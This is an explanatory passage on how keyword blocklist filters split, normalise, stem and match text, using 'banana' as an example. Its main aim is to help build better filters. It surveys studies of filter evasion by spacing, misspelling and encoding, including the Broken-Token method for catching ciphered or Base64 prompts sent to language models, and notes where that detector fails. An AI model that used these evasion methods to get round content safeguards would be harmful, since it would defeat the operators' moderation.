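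The social network Bluesky publishes the code of its "rules engine" for moderation. The engine's word splitter breaks text at underscores too, according to the tests in a copy of the code on Tangled, a code-hosting site. The table shows what the entry "banana" catches under each definition.

| Text | Only white space ends a word | Anything but a letter, digit or underscore ends it | Anything but a letter or digit ends it |
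|---|---|---|---|
| banana! | missed | caught | caught |
| banana's | missed | caught | caught |
| banana-flavoured | missed | caught | caught |
| banana_bread | missed | missed | caught |
| \_banana\_ | missed | missed | caught |

Programmers count the underscore as part of a word because they use it in variable names. Many chat applications use Markdown formatting, in which an underscore on each side of a word puts it in italics. A user who types `_banana_` just for emphasis therefore unintentionally gets the word past a filter that relies on `\b`.

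Apostrophes cause errors whether the filter splits words at them or keeps them as part of the word. If it splits, an entry for "banana" matches "banana's", but "can't" becomes "can" and "t", and an entry for "can't" matches neither token unless the filter splits the entry the same way and compares it as a phrase. If it keeps them, the entry for "banana" misses "banana's". Many phones also replace the straight apostrophe with a curly one, which has a different code point and which NFKC normalisation doesn't change. A splitter that treats only one of the two as part of a word will catch one spelling of "banana's" and miss the other.

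People also use symbols to mask letters, as in "b\*nana". Bluesky's ordinary splitter would turn this into "b" and "nana", neither of which is worth blocking. The tests on Tangled cover a second splitter that leaves asterisks, hyphens, underscores and number signs inside words. It keeps "foo\*bar" whole but splits "foo&bar", so an operator could add "b\*nana" to the blocklist. But with the second splitter alone, "banana-flavoured" also stays whole and doesn't match "banana". Running both splitters and blocking a match from either catches both forms.

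### Scripts written without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers don't normally put spaces between words. In the code on Tangled, the last step of Bluesky's splitter cuts the text at white space, so the sentence 我喜欢香蕉 ("I like bananas") remains one token and doesn't match the entry 香蕉 ("banana"). By its stated rule, ByteChef's filter also misses the word, because Unicode classifies the character just before it as a letter. The tests on Tangled include a Thai word, but it sits between a space and an exclamation mark, so they don't reveal the problem.

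Substring matching doesn't need word boundaries, but it also blocks unrelated terms that contain the blocked string. In July 2011, after rumours that the former Chinese leader Jiang Zemin had died, Chinese search services blocked his surname, 江. The character also means "river", so searches for the Yangtze (长江) stopped working.

The other option is a segmenter, a program that uses a dictionary or a trained model to predict where words begin and end. If the segmenter keeps 香蕉皮 ("banana skin") as one word, a whole-word filter with the entry 香蕉 misses it. Segmenters handle new nicknames especially poorly because no dictionary contains them yet. For the Chinese keyword libraries described earlier, substring matching with long entries is probably safer.

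Outside the Latin alphabet, keeping only letters and digits does the same kind of damage as removing accents. A function in Bluesky's code on Tangled deletes everything except letters and digits. Unicode classes Thai tone marks as marks, not letters, so the function turns ข้าว (rice) and ข่าว (news) into ขาว (white).

### Inserted and deleted spaces

A space inside a word defeats both substring and whole-word matching. "Ba nana" becomes the tokens "ba" and "nana", and neither is on the list. Spaces can go in any combination of the five gaps between the letters of "banana", so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 spaced forms. A deleted space affects only whole-word matching, which misses "ripebanana" because the token is longer than the entry.

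E-mail spammers used both methods. In *A Suffix Tree Approach To Email Filtering*, Pampapathi, Mirkin and Levene show one message containing "medica.tions" and another in which random letters are attached to the words on both sides. Both changes produce words that are unknown to a filter that works with whole words. Pampapathi and colleagues proposed comparing character sequences instead, since "medica" is still intact in the broken word and can count as evidence of spam.

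The forum filters that ignored spaces and punctuation caught such forms, but they also blocked "urban analysis". Bluesky also reduces text to letters and digits, producing what pkg.go.dev's *keyword* (2025), the documentation of its matching functions, calls a "slug". Bluesky checks slugs only for a small set of frequently abused slurs, and provides ordinary word tokens for matching against other lists.

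Another function documented on pkg.go.dev requires the whole slug to equal the blocked word. This suits usernames, which are short and often one word. Usernames need such a check because Bluesky's username splitter discards one-letter tokens. The test string "@a-b-c" on Tangled produces no tokens, and the username "b.a.n.a.n.a" would also leave nothing to compare with the list.

In longer texts, a filter can join up to six neighbouring tokens and compare each joined string with the complete entry. It then catches "ba nana" and "b a n a n a", while "urban analysis" passes because "urbananalysis" is longer than "banana". It would still wrongly flag "please ban Ana" on a chat server, because "ban" and "Ana" join to spell "banana".

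### Tests on hate-speech classifiers in 2018

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, measured how spaces and misspellings affect learned classifiers. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers, five that worked with words and two that worked with sequences of one to five characters. They then automatically altered the hateful test messages in six ways and ran every classifier on each altered set.

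They reported F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful messages the classifier flags. A score of 1 means no errors, and 0 means the classifier found none of the hateful messages.

| Change to the messages | Five word-based classifiers | Two character-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43–0.76 | 0.75 |
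| Two inner letters of a word swapped | 0.23–0.40 | 0.55–0.60 |
| A space inserted in each content word | 0.04–0.43 | 0.75 |
| All spaces deleted | 0.00–0.01 | 0.54–0.56 |

A word-based classifier of this kind has a fixed vocabulary and replaces any word outside it with the same "unknown" placeholder. Deleting all spaces turns the message into one unknown word, which leaves nothing to classify. A character-based classifier loses only the character sequences containing a space. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that deleting spaces hurts it more than inserting them because deletion removes all evidence of where words begin and end.

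Retraining on altered messages helped the word-based classifiers with inserted spaces, and their scores recovered to 0.34–0.66. It didn't help with deleted spaces, because each joined message is a new "word" that wasn't in the training data. For the character-based classifiers, the researchers removed spaces from all training and test text. This made inserted and deleted spaces irrelevant and lowered scores by at most three points, leaving them at 0.72–0.74.

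The two columns also differ in training data, since both character-based classifiers learned from Wikipedia comments and all five word-based ones from Twitter messages. Gröndahl and colleagues found that training data had a large effect on how robust a classifier was, so this difference could explain part of the gap for swapped letters. The fall to zero, however, follows from the placeholder and would occur with any training data.

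A whole-word blocklist has the same weakness as the word-based classifiers, because no token in a joined message equals an entry. The figures are weaker evidence about current classifiers, most of which read text in pieces smaller than words.

### Approximate matching

Nobody can list every misspelling of a word, but a filter can also match strings that are close to an entry. Closeness is usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, traces the measure in *Fuzziness* to Vladimir Levenshtein, who in 1965 counted replacements, insertions and deletions.

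A later version, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, also counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit. Elastic explains that the older version counts such a swap as two edits. A filter with a limit of one edit therefore catches "bnaana" only if it uses the later version.

For a word of n letters and an alphabet of 26, the number of one-edit variants is

n deletions + (n − 1) swaps + 25n replacements + 26(n + 1) insertions = 53n + 25

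For "banana" this gives 6 + 5 + 150 + 182 = 343. Six of the insertions are duplicates, because adding an "n" before or after an existing "n" produces the same string, so 337 variants remain. They include the misspelling "bannana" and the plural "bananas", but also the unrelated word "bandana".

A limit of one edit covers most accidental misspellings. Frederick Damerau found that about 80 per cent of human misspellings are one edit from the correct word. The limit doesn't cover deliberately inserted separators, since "b.a.n.a.n.a" is five insertions away from "banana". Raising it to five would let "banana" match almost any six-letter word that shares one letter with it in the same position, so a filter should deal with separators before it measures distance.

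A fixed limit causes the most false matches for short entries. The formula gives only 184 variants for the three-letter word "fig", but many of them are common words, such as "big", "pig", "fit", "fix" and "fog". Replacing one letter of "fig" produces 75 of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, or one in 234. Replacing one letter of "banana" produces 150 of about 309 million six-letter strings, or one in two million. Three-letter strings are also far more likely than six-letter strings to be English words.

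The filter produces more false matches if it looks for approximate matches inside longer words. "Fi" is one deletion away from "fig", so every message containing "first", "find" or "office" would match.

Guardrails AI's *Ban List* (2024), a check for banned words in a language model's output, allows one edit by default, whatever the length of the entry. In its documentation, the entry "athena" catches "A T H E N A". Removing the five spaces would take five edits, so the program presumably deletes spaces before comparing. In that case it would also block "the project that he named" and "path enabled", which both contain "athena" once the spaces are gone.

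The obvious improvement is to vary the limit with word length. Opster's *Elasticsearch Fuzzy Query* recommends an automatic setting that allows no edits for words of one or two characters, one edit for three to five, and two for six or more. This reduces false matches for short entries, but "banana" has six letters and so gets two edits. "Havana", "Panama" and "cabana" are all two replacements away, so a travel company that blocked "banana" under this setting would also block messages that mention any of them.

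Opster also describes a setting that requires the first characters to match exactly. Requiring the "b" rules out all three of these words, but not "bandana". The setting misses words whose first letter is misspelled, though this may matter little. Gröndahl and colleagues swapped only inner letters in their tests because, according to earlier psychological research, changes in the middle of a word interfere less with reading.

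A filter can also ignore an approximate match if the string is itself a dictionary word. This prevents false matches on "bandana", and on "Havana" if the dictionary contains place names. It doesn't prevent them on surnames, brand names or words from other languages if they aren't in the dictionary.

### Restoring words before a classifier reads them

A filter can use approximate matching to repair text for a classifier instead of blocking it directly. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, built such a filter for Perspective, Google's classifier for abusive comments, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1. The filter searched each comment for altered forms of 23 toxic terms, replaced any it found with the normal spelling, and sent the result to Perspective.

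The researchers generated 1,000 altered versions of each of 24 comments that Perspective scored as toxic, at each of two levels of alteration, for 48,000 in all. The program changed only the toxic terms, by substituting look-alike characters, inserting separators or repeating letters. On its own, Perspective gave the altered versions an average score of about 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments at the milder level and 22 at the stronger one.

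With the filter in front, the average score came within 0.03 of the original for all but three comments at the milder level and all but four at the stronger one. The largest remaining gaps were 0.15 and 0.26. Processing took roughly twice as long, partly because it called a second web service.

The test favoured the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the list of terms from the 24 test comments, so the list covered every toxic word in the test. They also altered the comments with the scheme from the earlier paper that introduced the filter. They didn't run the filter on ordinary comments, so the experiment gives no false positive rate. Perspective was also changing, and its scores for the original comments rose between February and September 2017.

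Even so, the design has an advantage over a blocklist with approximate matching. If the filter wrongly changes "bandana" to "banana", the classifier still uses the rest of the sentence and may classify the message as harmless, whereas a blocklist that made the same mistake would block it.

### Word tokens and subword tokens

Unlike the filter, which splits text into words, a language model splits it into subword tokens. These come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Most models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times.

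The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns frequent words into one or two long tokens. A rare string has no token of its own, so the tokenizer builds it from short ones. It can do this for any string, whereas the word-based classifiers of 2018 replaced words outside their vocabulary with a placeholder.

Whether a filter finds "banana" depends only on the filter's word tokens. The model's subword tokens affect how easily it can recover the word. A single space in the middle of the word can therefore make the filter miss it, even though the model still receives all six letters in order.

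### Flagging disguised text by its short tokens

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the tokenizer to detect disguised text, by dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of subword tokens. The ratio is high for ordinary English, because most of its words have long tokens, and low for disguised text. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

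The method flags a prompt when the ratio falls below a threshold. It needs no list and no knowledge of the disguise, and it adds almost no computation because the service has to split the prompt into subword tokens anyway.

For the test, Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: the letter-shift cipher, reversed text, digits for letters, binary code and Base64, a standard way of writing data in letters and digits. They used the tokenizers of four models and chose the best threshold for each tokenizer.

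| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each of the other four encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The paper gives no separate false positive rate, but its accuracies set an upper limit. Half of the prompts behind each figure are ordinary, so an accuracy of 99.4 per cent means the method flagged at most 1.2 per cent of ordinary prompts. The same calculation gives limits of 0.4 per cent for Llama 3.2 and 0.8 per cent for the other two. The true rates are probably close to these limits, because four very different encodings have the same accuracy under each tokenizer, which suggests that nearly all the errors came from the ordinary prompts the four tests share. At these limits, a service with a million ordinary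 prompts a day would flag between 4,000 and 12,000 of them.

Zychlinski and Kainan don't describe a test on prompts they hadn't used to choose the thresholds. Choosing one number using about 120,000 prompts probably inflated the accuracy only slightly. A bigger uncertainty is how well seven collections of English prompts represent what people type into a particular service.

The method does poorly on Chinese and Arabic, which have so few characters per token that the ratio no longer separates them from disguised English. The researchers therefore run a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which breaks a Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding these tokens one at a time gives a longer string than the original, whereas English text keeps its length. The filter can use this difference to identify and exempt Chinese and Arabic text, but it then misses disguised text in those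 languages.

Other legitimate text could also fall below the threshold, such as Base64 strings, encryption keys, DNA sequences and columns of product codes. Languages that use the Latin alphabet but are rare in the tokenizer's training text are also at risk, because the GPT-2 check looks for a different script and may not exempt them. The paper gives no error rates for any of these cases.

The method also calculates one ratio for the whole prompt, while keyword evasion often disguises only one word. Suppose the 613-character passage contained one disguised word that needed three extra tokens. The ratio would fall from 4.8 to 4.7, still far above every threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore propose a sliding window, which calculates the ratio for every run of five tokens. If the tokenizer cuts "b.a.n.a.n.a" into pieces of one or two characters, a window inside it has a ratio of at most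 two and triggers the filter.

The paper illustrates the window with a single mixed text and reports no error rate. The windowed version probably produces more false positives than the whole-prompt version, because a 128-token prompt has 124 windows and one low ratio is enough to flag it. A phone number or an unusual surname might produce that ratio. The method might also miss text with deleted spaces, though the paper doesn't test this. Deleting spaces reduced the 2018 word-based classifiers to zero, but the tokenizer may still find long, familiar pieces in "ripebananabread", which could leave the ratio almost normal.

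A low ratio shows that the text is unusual but doesn't identify any hidden word. A service could use it to choose which messages get a slower check, such as a classifier or a second pass through the blocklist after decoding. A developer who pasted in an encryption key would wait slightly longer for an answer instead of getting a refusal.

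## Stemming, lemmatization and stopword removal

If a blocklist contains "banana", whole-word matching misses "bananas", and approximate matching catches it but also catches "bandana". Search engines have long handled plurals by reducing each word to a base form before comparing words. A stemmer cuts off endings by rule, and a lemmatizer replaces a word with its dictionary form. Search engines also tend to discard stopwords, which are frequent words such as "the" or "not" that rarely help find a document.

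Keyword filters have borrowed all three steps (NVIDIA's Cosmos blocklist, for example, uses lemmatization). Treating two unrelated words as one does more harm in a filter than in a search engine, because the filter blocks somebody's message, while the search engine only returns an irrelevant result that the user can skip.

### The rules of the Porter stemmer

Martin Porter's *An algorithm for suffix stripping* (1980) introduced the best-known English stemmer, which he designed for searching collections of documents. Porter also created Snowball, a small programming language for writing stemmers, and Snowball's *The Porter stemming algorithm* reprints the stemmer's rules.

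Each rule consists of an ending, a replacement and usually a condition on the part of the word before the ending. Most conditions use a number m, called the measure. If C is a run of consonants and V a run of vowels, every word has the form

[C](VC)ᵐ[V]

where square brackets mark optional parts. "Banana" divides into b-an-an-a, so m = 2. "Tree" has m = 0, because no consonant follows its vowels.

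The rules come in five steps. Step 1 removes plural endings, "-ed" and "-ing", and turns a final "y" into "i". Steps 2 to 4 shorten or remove longer endings such as "-ization" and "-ness", and step 5 removes a final "e" or reduces a final double "l" to one. When several endings in a group of rules fit a word, only the rule for the longest one applies.

| Word | What the rules do | Stem |
|---|---|---|
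| bananas | remove "s" | banana |
| organization | shorten "ization" to "ize", then remove "ize" | organ |
| university | turn "y" into "i", then remove "iti" | univers |
| universe | remove "e" | univers |
| running | remove "ing", then one "n" | run |
| runner | nothing, because "er" needs m above 1 and "runn" has m = 1 | runner |
| ran | nothing | ran |

For "banana" the stemmer does what an operator would want. It adds the plural to the matched set and hardly any other real word.

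### Over-stemming and under-stemming

Over-stemming gives unrelated words the same stem. A filter with the entry "organ" also blocks "organization", "organizer" and "organic", and one with the entry "university" also blocks "universe" and "universal". Short words can cause more false matches. The rules turn "news" into "new", so an entry for "news" would block every message containing the word "new".

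Under-stemming gives related words different stems. No rule connects "ran" to "run", because they differ in the middle. Irregular plurals have the same problem, since "loaf" stays "loaf" while "loaves" becomes "loav". The operator has to add such forms to the blocklist by hand, but each entry has only a few.

An exception list can prevent over-stemming. The database program PostgreSQL uses Snowball stemmers for text search, and its *Dictionaries* documentation describes how to stop the English one from reducing "Paris" to "pari". The administrator puts a list containing the line "Paris paris" before the stemmer, and any word found in the list skips the stemmer. A filter could protect "organization" in the same way, but "organizations" would need its own line, or the stemmer would still reduce it to "organ".

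As with case folding, the filter must stem the blocklist as well as the message, or the entry "university" will never match the stemmed word "univers". It must also stem each only once. If the operator saves the stem "univers" in the blocklist and the program stems the list again when it loads, the rules remove the "s" as a plural ending, then the "er", and leave "univ". Stemming never changes "banana", so a test with that word alone wouldn't reveal either mistake.

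### Lemmatization

A lemmatizer looks up each word in a dictionary that maps the forms of a word to one base form. It can reduce "ran" to "run" and "loaves" to "loaf" without reducing "organization" to "organ".

The correct lemma often depends on the sentence. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (Braga, Milanese and Pasi, 2025) gives the example of "saw", whose lemma is "see" when it is a verb and "saw" when it means the tool. Even as a noun, "leaves" can come from "leaf" or from "leave", meaning an absence from work. A lemmatizer may need a second program to guess the part of speech, and that program can be wrong, especially on short or ungrammatical chat messages.

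A filter can avoid guessing a word's base form by checking every possible one. PostgreSQL's dictionaries may return several forms for one word, and a filter that did the same for "leaves" would compare both "leaf" and "leave" with the blocklist. If "leaf" were on the list, the filter would catch every use of "leaves" as its plural, but it would also block "she leaves at noon".

Some lexicons can also split compounds. PostgreSQL's manual shows a Norwegian dictionary that splits "sjokoladefabrikk" (chocolate factory) into "sjokolade" and "fabrikk" and keeps the whole word as well. With a German dictionary of this kind, a filter could match "Banane" in "Bananenschale", which a whole-word filter misses, without matching "sex" in "Staatsexamen".

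Braga and colleagues tested whether language models could replace these programs, because the models can take the sentence into account. They gave five open models a description of each task, a few examples and the text. The models' lemmas matched those of spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, for 77 to 83 per cent of words in English text and 51 to 70 per cent in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, so the model may have had the better answer in some cases.

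Classifiers trained on the models' output sometimes did better than those trained on conventionally processed text, by up to 6 per cent on the F1 measure, but a blocklist has less to gain. When the researchers asked for stopword removal in English, the models also deleted between 13 and 30 per cent of the words that were not on the standard stopword list. If "banana" is among them, the filter has nothing to match. The models also chose their words partly at random, so the same message could give a different result on the next run, and the operator would lose the predictability that makes a blocklist worth keeping.

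### Misspelled words and the steps that must come first

A stemmer processes any string, whether or not it is a word. It turns "b4nanas" into "b4nana" and "bannanas" into "bannana", which removes the plural but leaves the misspelling. A lemmatizer has no entry for either string, and many lemmatizers return unknown words unchanged. PostgreSQL discards a word that none of its dictionaries recognises, so a search set up with only a lexicon would drop "b4nanas" from the text.

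| Word in the message | Porter stemmer | Lexicon only |
|---|---|---|
| bananas | banana | banana |
| ran | ran | run |
| bannanas | bannana | unchanged or discarded |
| b4nanas | b4nana | unchanged or discarded |
| banana5 (5 for s) | banana5 | unchanged or discarded |

PostgreSQL's manual recommends putting a lexicon first and a stemmer last, so that the stemmer handles words missing from the lexicon. This order can give two forms of one word different base forms. The lexicon leaves "university" unchanged, while the misspelled plural "universitys" goes to the stemmer and becomes "univers". A filter that uses both should compare stems as well as dictionary forms, and accept the false positives of each.

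The last row of the table shows why character normalisation has to come before either step. If the filter first replaces 5 with "s", "banana5" becomes "bananas", and the stemmer reduces it to "banana". If the stemmer runs first, it finds no ending to remove, and the later substitution produces "bananas", which doesn't match the stemmed entry "banana".

The other character steps belong before stemming for the same reason. Most stemmers store endings in lowercase, so they leave the "S" on "BANANAS" unless the filter has already converted the word to lowercase. A Cyrillic "ѕ" or an invisible character at the end of the word also hides the plural. PostgreSQL's manual suggests removing accents before the main dictionaries. Repeated letters should also be reduced before stemming, because the rules protect a final "ss", as in "caress", so they leave "bananasss" unchanged.

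However, some character steps change ordinary letters that the stemmer needs:

- The full Unicode look-alike table turns "adjustment" into "adjustrnent", from which the stemmer removes only "ent", so it no longer matches "adjust".
- Replacing "i", "l" and "1" with the same letter turns "peeling" into "peellng", which no longer ends in "ing".
- Reducing every double letter to one turns "hopping" into "hoping", whose stem is "hope".

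The milder versions of these steps described earlier avoid all three problems.

Approximate matching works better before stemming for some misspellings and after it for others. "Bannanas" is two edits from "banana", but its stem "bannana" is only one edit away, so a filter with a limit of one edit catches it only after stemming. The same filter catches "orgnaization" only before stemming, when it is one swap away from "organization". The swap lowers the measure of the part before "ization" from 2 to 1, so the stemmer can't remove "ize", and the resulting stem "orgnaiz" is three edits from "organ", the stem of "organization". A filter that measures distance both before and after stemming catches both misspellings.

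### Stopwords in phrase entries

Stopword removal doesn't help with a one-word entry such as "banana", because the surrounding stopwords don't affect whether it matches. With a phrase, it lets one entry catch several wordings. The entry "bread and bananas" also matches "bread with the bananas", because stopword removal and stemming reduce both to "bread banana".

This works only if the filter closes the gaps left by removed stopwords. PostgreSQL keeps them by default. According to PostgreSQL's *Text Search Functions and Operators*, a phrase search for "The Cat and Rats" looks for "cat" and "rat" exactly two positions apart, so any single word can stand between them, not only a stopword. PostgreSQL's thesaurus, a table that replaces phrases with other terms, has a stricter option. The administrator can write a question mark where only a stopword may stand.

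Here is the entry "bread and bananas" under each treatment:

| Text | Gap closed | Distance kept | Question mark for one stopword |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread with bananas | caught | caught | caught |
| bread with the bananas | caught | missed | missed |
| bread beats bananas | passes, correctly | blocked, wrongly | passes, correctly |
| bread not bananas | blocked, wrongly | blocked, wrongly | blocked, wrongly |

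Closing the gap is probably best for a blocklist, since a writer can add "the" without noticing. But closing it can also join words from separate sentences, so the filter should not match a phrase across a full stop. None of the three treatments helps with the last row, because "not" is a stopword too.

### Negation and contractions

Suppose an operator wants to block the phrase "does not eat bananas" because it gives false health advice when it appears in a list of model patients' habits. Stopword removal drops "does" and "not", and stemming or lemmatization reduces "bananas" to "banana", so the blocklist entry becomes "eat banana". The filter then also blocks "she eats bananas every day", which means the opposite.

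Stopword removal can delete "not" but keep the contraction "n't". *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English stopword lists and found that most contain "not" but only one contains "n't". Several common tokenizers, including spaCy's, split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", so the blocklist entry "doesn't eat bananas" becomes "n't eat banana". This entry doesn't match "she eats bananas", but it also misses "he does not eat bananas", because the filter has removed the "not".

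A stopword list can also miss words when it doesn't match how the tokenizer splits them. The tokenizer of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, splits "doesn't" at the apostrophe and discards the single letter "t", leaving "doesn", which wasn't on scikit-learn's own stopword list. The list did contain "hasnt", which the tokenizer would never produce from "hasn't". Nothman and colleagues found no software package that documented how its stopword list and tokenizer fit together.

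They suggest running the tokenizer over the stopword list, so that a list containing "doesn't" also contains "n't". This makes the two spellings in the example agree, but only by removing the negation from both. It can also create stopwords by accident. If a tokenizer reduces "won't" to "won", the filter will discard the past tense of "win".

For a blocklist, it seems better to replace "n't" with "not" and take "not" off the stopword list. Braga and colleagues kept "not" when they prepared social media posts for classification, because it can reverse a post's sentiment. Keeping the word helps only entries that include it. The entry "eat bananas" still matches "does not eat bananas", because the two words are adjacent there too.

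### Entries that shrink or disappear

If a filter discards "this" and "is" and stems the remaining word, Discord's phrase entry "this is bananas" becomes "banana" and blocks every mention of the fruit. The operator's list still shows the full phrase, so the operator can't tell from the screen what is causing the false positives.

Removing stopwords from an entry made only of stopwords leaves it empty. In Crunchy Data's *Additional Features*, a copy of part of the PostgreSQL manual, a search for "the any" produces a notice that the query contains only stopwords and was ignored. A blocklist entry treated this way would never match. A filter without such a check may instead catch every message, because an empty string occurs inside every string and so counts as a match under the definition used so far.

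Stopword removal can delete every word of an ordinary-looking phrase. Until 2011, scikit-learn's stopword list included "computer", and in 2018 it still included "system". Filtering with the earlier list would have removed the whole phrase "computer system".

Two filters with identical blocklists can easily block different messages if they remove different stopwords. The stopword lists that Nothman and colleagues compared range from 24 words to 988. Together they contain 2,066 different words, of which only 64 appear on more than 80 per cent of the lists and 807 appear on just one.

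### One phrase under two orders

The order of stopword removal and stemming also changes what a phrase entry catches. For example, a filter might have the entry "this canned banana" and a stopword list that includes "the", "this", "can", "of", "is" and "be". It processes messages and entries the same way and treats the words left after stopword removal as adjacent.

If it removes stopwords first, it drops "this". The stemmer then turns "canned" into "can", and the entry becomes "can banana".

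If a filter stems words before removing stopwords, "this canned banana" first becomes "thi can banana". The stopword list includes "can" but not "thi", so the filter keeps "thi banana".

| Test sentence | Stopwords, then stemming | Stemming, then stopwords |
|---|---|---|
| Try this canned banana. | caught | caught |
| Try the canned bananas. | caught | missed |
| This can of bananas is cheap. | missed | caught |
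| Try this banana. | passes, correctly | blocked, wrongly |
| Can this banana be frozen? | passes, correctly | blocked, wrongly |

Each order catches two of the three sentences about canned bananas, but stemming first also blocks both harmless sentences. Stemming first catches "This can of bananas" only by accident, because the processed blocklist entry no longer contains anything about cans.

Without stopword removal, the entry would be "thi can banana" and would catch only the first sentence. A developer who noticed the problem with "thi" might stem the stopword list too. The filter would then drop "thi" and "can", leave only "banana", and block all five sentences.

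With a stemmer, it is safer to remove stopwords first, as PostgreSQL's Snowball dictionaries do. Its Ispell dictionaries, which rely on a lexicon, normalise each word before checking the stopword list. This doesn't produce "thi", because a lexicon leaves "this" intact. But if the lexicon reduces "canned" to the verb "can", the filter will discard it as a stopword, and the entry will again be reduced to "banana". A developer who replaces a stemmer with a lexicon should therefore recheck the order.

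### A Taboo card that banned "per" and "la"

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play it in Italian, using 194 cards copied from a physical game. They tested two open models, Google's small Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the second both with and without reasoning before it answered.

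The study compared several ways of keeping the forbidden words out of the descriptions. Two of them work much like a blocklist. They use the same Italian stemmer and lemmatizer but apply the result at different points.

Before the model starts writing, the first method finds the stems and dictionary forms of the forbidden words. It then bans every subword token in the model's vocabulary that begins with one of these forms or is itself the beginning of one. During writing, the program gives each banned token a score of minus infinity, so the model can't choose it.

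The second method checks each word only after the model has finished it, comparing the word's stem and dictionary form with the forbidden ones. If they match, the program goes back to the start of the word, blocks the word's first token at that position, and lets the model continue from there.

On one card, the word to describe is "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise. Its forbidden expressions include "per la miseria", another exclamation, roughly "what a misery". The first method split this phrase into words and treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden stems. It banned 2,171 tokens on that card, including common prepositions and articles. It also banned "larghezza" (width) because it begins with "la", and the English word "permitting" because it begins with "per".

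The first method banned an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145. The card with "per la miseria" is an extreme case, though its 2,171 tokens are still less than 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Which tokens are banned matters more than how many, since Italian is hard to write without its short function words.

Candussio and colleagues report that the second method left "per" and "la" available on this card. Matching whole words explains why "larghezza" and "permitting" were allowed, but "per" and "la" are whole words themselves and would have matched if they were still on the list of forbidden stems. The second method must also have handled the phrase differently, and the paper doesn't explain how. The comparison therefore mixes two corrections, matching whole words and leaving function words out of the ban.

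The wide bans did little measurable harm to the game overall. In the table, a description is valid if it doesn't contain a forbidden word, a related form of one, or the answer.

| Model | Instruction in the prompt only | Bans fixed in advance | Whole words checked during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

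For Gemma, the last two columns differ by four cards out of 194. Neither method let a forbidden word through, and every failure was a description that gave away the answer. With gpt-oss-20b, the whole-word check let through a few forbidden words or related forms, although it is meant to block them.

The descriptions were also about equally easy to guess. The researchers asked each model to guess Gemma's answers and counted how often the first token of the right word was among the ten most likely. When Gemma guessed, this happened for 17.5 per cent of the descriptions written under fixed bans and 17.0 per cent of those written under the whole-word check. When gpt-oss-20b guessed, the figures were 7.7 and 8.8 per cent.

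A model that can't use one word can usually choose another, which may be why the wide bans did so little harm. But in the part of the study with human guessers, about 6 per cent of the descriptions written under either kind of ban slipped into another language, while those written from an instruction alone stayed in Italian. A blocklist with only Italian entries wouldn't catch a forbidden word in English.

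An input filter that made the same mistake would do far more harm, because it can't choose a different word for the user. An Italian service that split "per la miseria" into three separate entries would block nearly every message it received. The operator would notice that at once, but a less common word added by accident, such as "won" from "won't", could stay on the list for months.

The mistake happened because the program processed a three-word phrase as if it were three words of ordinary text. Entries need more care than messages because an error in an entry affects every message that follows, not just one. They are also much easier to check because their number is limited. Before loading a new list, an operator can print each entry in its processed form, reject any that are empty, and count how many words in an ordinary dictionary each one matches. "Banana" should match two, itself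 and its plural. An entry that matches hundreds, or a phrase that has been reduced to a single word, needs review.

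## Predicting what a deployed filter will catch

An operator can see what the filter searches for by printing each blocklist entry in its processed form. An operator who also knows the preprocessing steps and the matching rule can predict which spellings the filter will catch before running it. If a prediction is wrong, the operator has misunderstood some part of the filter and can easily find out which part by testing a harmless word such as "banana".

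### The procedure

1. Write down every step that changes the text, in the order in which the program runs them, and whether it changes the entries in the same way. Add the matching rule, including what ends a word. Where neither the code nor the documentation settles a point, write "unknown".
2. Apply the steps to one entry by hand and work out which variants belong to its matched set.
3. Choose pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as "I ate a banana" and "I ate a BANANA".
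4. Write the expected result next to each text.
5. Run the texts through the filter, and record which entry and which part of the service responded.
6. Explain every mismatch, correct the description from step 1, and predict again.

The written prediction matters because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. If the filter misses "bananas", an operator who made no prediction may decide it was meant to match only whole words.

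It is hard to infer a filter's rule from two prompts that differ in several ways. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, the model card for the safety filters of its Cosmos video models, gives two sample prompts. The guardrail allows "A dog is playing with a ball" and blocks "A man wearing only socks". The only word they share is "a", so the trigger could be "only", "wearing only" or some longer phrase. Comparing the blocked prompt with "A man wearing socks" would be more useful, because if the shorter prompt passed, the rule would have to involve "only".

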